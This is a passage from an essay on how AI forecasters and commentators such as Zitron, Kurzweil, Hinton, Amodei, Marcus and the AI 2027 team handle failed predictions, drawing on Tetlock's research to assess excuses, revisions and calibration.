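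Experts often said that a failed prediction had nearly come true, but Collins notes that almost none of them allowed their rivals the same excuse. Applying it fairly also means discounting narrow successes. The AI systems that won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad scored exactly the minimum for a gold medal, so people who had predicted no gold were one point away from being right. If Christiano could claim a near miss in his bet with Yudkowsky, then Yudkowsky's win was narrow. Tetlock tried giving partial credit for near misses, but the hedgehogs matched the foxes only when the adjustments were implausibly large.

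A claim that only the timing was off is easiest to check when the original forecast was precise. One prediction in Taylor's collection was that a model as good as OpenAI's o3 that fit in a specified amount of memory could be available by the third quarter of 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released one model that scored below o3, then in the fourth quarter released another that scored about the same. Taylor graded the prediction "False, but close", which seems right.

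Moving the date of a prediction is sometimes reasonable rather than evasive. Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has the same chance of happening each year until it occurs, and a 50% chance of happening within five years. If five years pass without it, the same assumption gives a 50% chance for the next five. But she should also start to doubt the assumption. If fifteen years pass without the event, she has seen an outcome that the assumption made only 12.5% likely.

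Some hedgehogs said the study was too short and that long-term trends would prove them right. Collins points out that they held opposing ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about those trends. The same applies when people who expect AI to transform the world and people who expect it to disappoint both say that time will prove them right.

### Zitron, Kurzweil and the reasons behind a forecast

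Dan Luu's *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record* (2026) examines the forecasts of Zitron, the most widely cited AI sceptic Luu had come across. A Reddit user had already listed Zitron's failed predictions, but in a forum for enthusiasts of rapid AI progress, and Luu wanted a less partisan selection. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for good or bad ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu sometimes disagreed with ChatGPT's reading of the posts, and also removed claims that were untestable or almost certain to be true.

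According to one item on the Reddit list, Zitron predicted that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. He had actually written that the company would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu did not count this as a success, because a company that spends more than it earns has almost no other option. Including such claims can make a record look much better. Nine failed forecasts at 99% have an average Brier score of 0.98, but adding 91 near-certain predictions that come true lowers the average to 0.09.

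Luu judged Zitron's resolved predictions generally wrong. Google had forecast that its Gemini assistant would reach 500 million users, which Zitron called "a number so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired". Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline. Zitron also repeatedly said that language models could not improve much further.

Luu checked the reasoning separately, because someone can have sensible reasons for a forecast that fails or bad reasons for one that succeeds. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron said that Meta was dying and that Google and Microsoft were pushing AI because they no longer knew how to grow. In 2025, revenue rose by 22% at Meta, 15% at Google's parent company and 17% at Microsoft. For Meta, Zitron had relied on an outside firm's estimate that Facebook was losing users, although most estimates showed it gaining them. His claims also conflicted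 with each other, because if Google was desperate enough to put AI into everything, it could easily have given Gemini 500 million users.

The separate check can also help a forecaster. In an earlier review, Luu thought the programmer Steve Yegge deserved more credit than his already good score gave him, because his reasoning was sound and his wrong predictions were usually in the right direction.

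Luu's review has weaknesses. One person made all the judgements, and Luu expects that some are mistaken. Luu has already corrected one after a reader noticed that Zitron probably meant a different OpenAI model. Luu also treats Zitron's most emphatic statements as predictions made with at least 99.9999% confidence, but nobody can infer such a precise number from an insult. The conclusion doesn't depend on that number, because several failures at 90% confidence would already be damaging.

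In one post, Zitron stood by his prediction but wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time". Luu found that Zitron then made fewer dated claims and more claims that nobody could refute, and suspects the earlier failures were the reason. In January 2026, Zitron said that models were basically the same as a year before, though later that year he conceded limited improvement. Denying that the outcome happened leaves no failure to explain, so it protects a forecast better than any of Tetlock's seven defences.

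Some of his supporters say that he is just early. That could still be true of a prediction that a company will collapse, but not of a claim that AI would stop improving in 2024. Even if AI stopped improving in 2030, that claim would still be wrong, because the models of 2026 are better than those of 2024.

Luu thinks Zitron most resembles Ray Kurzweil, a futurist with the opposite opinion of progress. Both support their claims with numbers that Luu finds unconvincing on inspection, and both replace failed predictions with similar ones for a later date. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted unlimited lifespans by 2011. His admirers say 86% of one set of his predictions were accurate, while Luu says 7% of the same set were. Luu says futurists can often claim that a quarter of their predictions came true but took two to twenty times as long as they said. Anyone who ignores the dates can count these as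 successes, so an accuracy figure means little without its grading rules.

Experts can keep making an argument for decades after its predictions fail. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who predicted mass famine in *The Population Bomb* (1968), said in 1971 that he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. He later admitted that he would have lost the bet, but added that England was having all kinds of problems. One wrong prediction at even odds is weak evidence against a forecaster. But in 2015 Ehrlich said that his language about overpopulation would now be even more apocalyptic than in the book, so the failures had not made his later warnings more cautious.

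### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, made his most famous failed prediction at a conference in Toronto in 2016. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) quotes him as saying, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was completely obvious that AI would outperform them within five years. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he allowed for ten years at most. Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that neither of the two AI researchers on stage with Hinton objected.

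Radiologists have done well since the 2016 prediction. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employs 400 of them, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The American College of Radiology expects the country's supply of radiologists to grow by 26% over 30 years. Radiologists' average salary was $571,000 in 2025.

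These figures refute the advice more directly than they refute the prediction. Gans separates the two; employment can rise even if AI becomes better than people at reading scans. Suppose radiologists spend 40% of their time reading scans and AI halves that. Each then has 20% less work, but if patients need 25% more radiology, the hospital needs just as many radiologists. One Mayo Clinic radiologist still has a job even though a tool she helped develop saves her 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney scan.

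In May 2025, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he said he was wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects AI to make radiologists "a whole lot more efficient" (quoted in The Decoder).

Hinton responded better than most. He publicly admitted the error, identified part of what he got wrong, and made a different forecast. However, his claim about the direction is only half right. AI has become more useful for reading scans, as he expected, but "stop training radiologists" implied that hospitals would need fewer of them. A future in which AI makes radiologists more efficient is a different outcome, not just a delay in the one he predicted.

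He also couldn't defend the advice as erring on the safe side. The Decoder points out that patient care could have suffered severely if medicine had followed it. Hospitals can't quickly make up for specialists who were never trained, whereas a few surplus trainees could have moved to other fields.

### Amodei, Marcus and the terms of a prediction

One defence of a failed prediction is that the question was a bad test. This defence could apply to Dario Amodei's March 2025 forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, because he didn't specify whose code he meant or how to measure the share. If an engineer has AI produce 900 routine lines and spends the rest of the day writing the 100 hardest lines herself, AI has written 90% of the code but done much less than 90% of the work. Taylor marked the forecast false because she cares about how much of the work AI does,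 not how many lines it writes.

Someone who cares about lines of code could reasonably object to that reason, but would still need to show that AI had written 90% of some identifiable body of code by the deadline. A figure from Anthropic alone would not cover the whole industry, and a figure from 2026 would come too late. The later figure could support the direction of the forecast, but Amodei's range spanned only three months, so timing was a large part of what he predicted.

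Another forecast in Taylor's collection, by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is easier to check because it specifies which code it covers. He guessed that within 12 to 18 months AI would write most of the code for Meta's projects to build coding agents. He said he didn't mean autocomplete, which would have been the easiest way to reach the target. Outsiders would still need Meta's records to grade the forecast.

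The sceptic Gary Marcus has made both precise and vague forecasts. For 2025, he correctly predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. That forecast had a number, a deadline and a list of tasks. He added that he wouldn't be shocked if none were reliably solved, which commits him to very little. Taylor thinks AI can perhaps pass one of the tasks, a test of reading comprehension. For 2026, Marcus predicted that domestic robots would be "all demo and very little product". If a company sells 5,000 of them this year, he and his critics could each claim to be right.

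Forecasters who grade their own predictions can avoid some of this. Taylor attributed her failed forecast about the word puzzle to unexpected progress, especially from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Another forecaster in her collection had expected researchers to abandon a popular training method called Adam. He said the result was more mixed than he had expected and he had overestimated how quickly people would improve on one of Adam's rivals. Both explanations give readers something to look for in the person's next forecast.

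### How *AI 2027* got its date

When *AI 2027* was published in April 2025, its timeline was earlier than Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the two were close when the team started writing in 2024, but Kokotajlo's median then moved later. The team kept the original timeline because moving the scenario to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

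Lifland says the team still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, which is compatible with a later median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, 15% in 2027, 13% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 7% in 2030, and the rest later. Her most likely year is 2027, but her median is 2030. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that is only weak evidence against her forecast, but readers who took the title for a firm prediction will think she failed.

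The same problem affects the scenario's details. The authors had to choose specific goals for their imaginary AI systems, for example, and Lifland recalls giving their choice perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. If a very strange event has a 3% chance each month, there is a 52% chance of at least one within two years, so a scenario that leaves out all such events can be unrealistically tame. Lifland thinks they should probably have included more of them, although that would have given critics more to attack.

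In Tetlock's experiments, imagining a future in detail made it seem more likely, and this affected the open-minded foxes most. When he asked experts to break a question about Canada's future into many branching scenarios, their probabilities added up to 158% on average, and the foxes' to 209%. So people who spend a year writing a detailed scenario might come to believe in it more. Kokotajlo instead moved his forecast date away from his scenario's, which is a small point in his favour.

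The team's forecasts moved later again after publication. Taylor's collection gives 2028 as the original rough median for a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading AI company, but faster and more cheaply. It also includes a later run of the team's model, with every setting at Lifland's median value, that puts a similar milestone in May 2031. The definitions may differ slightly, but the forecast clearly moved back by about three years in well under a year.

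Critics can fairly count that as evidence that the first forecast was too confident or badly modelled. But the team published the new model, acknowledged that its scenario had predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred, and later revised its forecast toward faster progress. Revisions in both directions are a healthy sign, because a forecaster who expects her next revision to push the date back should push it back now.

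### What admitting a mistake costs

In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a post explaining how its forecasts had changed, subtitled "Correcting common misunderstandings". Readers can easily misunderstand a revision if they learn from a headline that a forecaster has moved her date, but not what she originally meant or why she changed her mind. Her opponents can also quote each update against her, a problem that someone who never gave a date avoids.

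People may keep bringing up an expert's error after the expert admits it. Fourteen months after Hinton publicly revised his view, Quiroz-Gutierrez still introduced him in *Fortune* as the man who had declared radiologists obsolete. AuntMinnie had called his prediction "completely off the mark" while reporting his admission. Both articles described the prediction accurately, but another expert might conclude that keeping quiet is safer.

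Confident people also attract more attention to begin with. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that sounding unsure is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants to be in the media. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who thinks provocative opinions win followers, whose approval encourages more extreme opinions. Eventually, in his view, the opinion becomes an identity that the person can't change. Luu is somewhat optimistic, because the programmer Simon Willison writes about AI without sensationalism, and Luu guesses that more programmers read Willison than Zitron.

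Suppose a failed prediction leaves a listener thinking there is a 20% chance that an expert is calibrated. If calibrated experts openly explain such failures 70% of the time and overconfident ones only 30%, an open explanation should raise that chance to 37%, and silence should lower it to about 10%. The expert who explains therefore regains some of the listener's trust, but not all of it. Nobody has measured these rates for AI experts. Tetlock's foxes changed their minds more readily and forecast more accurately than his hedgehogs, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

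If listeners rewarded every apology, overconfident experts would learn to apologise. Once 60% of them apologised, the same explanation would raise the listener's estimate only from 20% to 23%. A change in later forecasts is harder to fake. If an expert says she underestimated AI but then gives the same low numbers for next year, she has shown that she didn't mean it.
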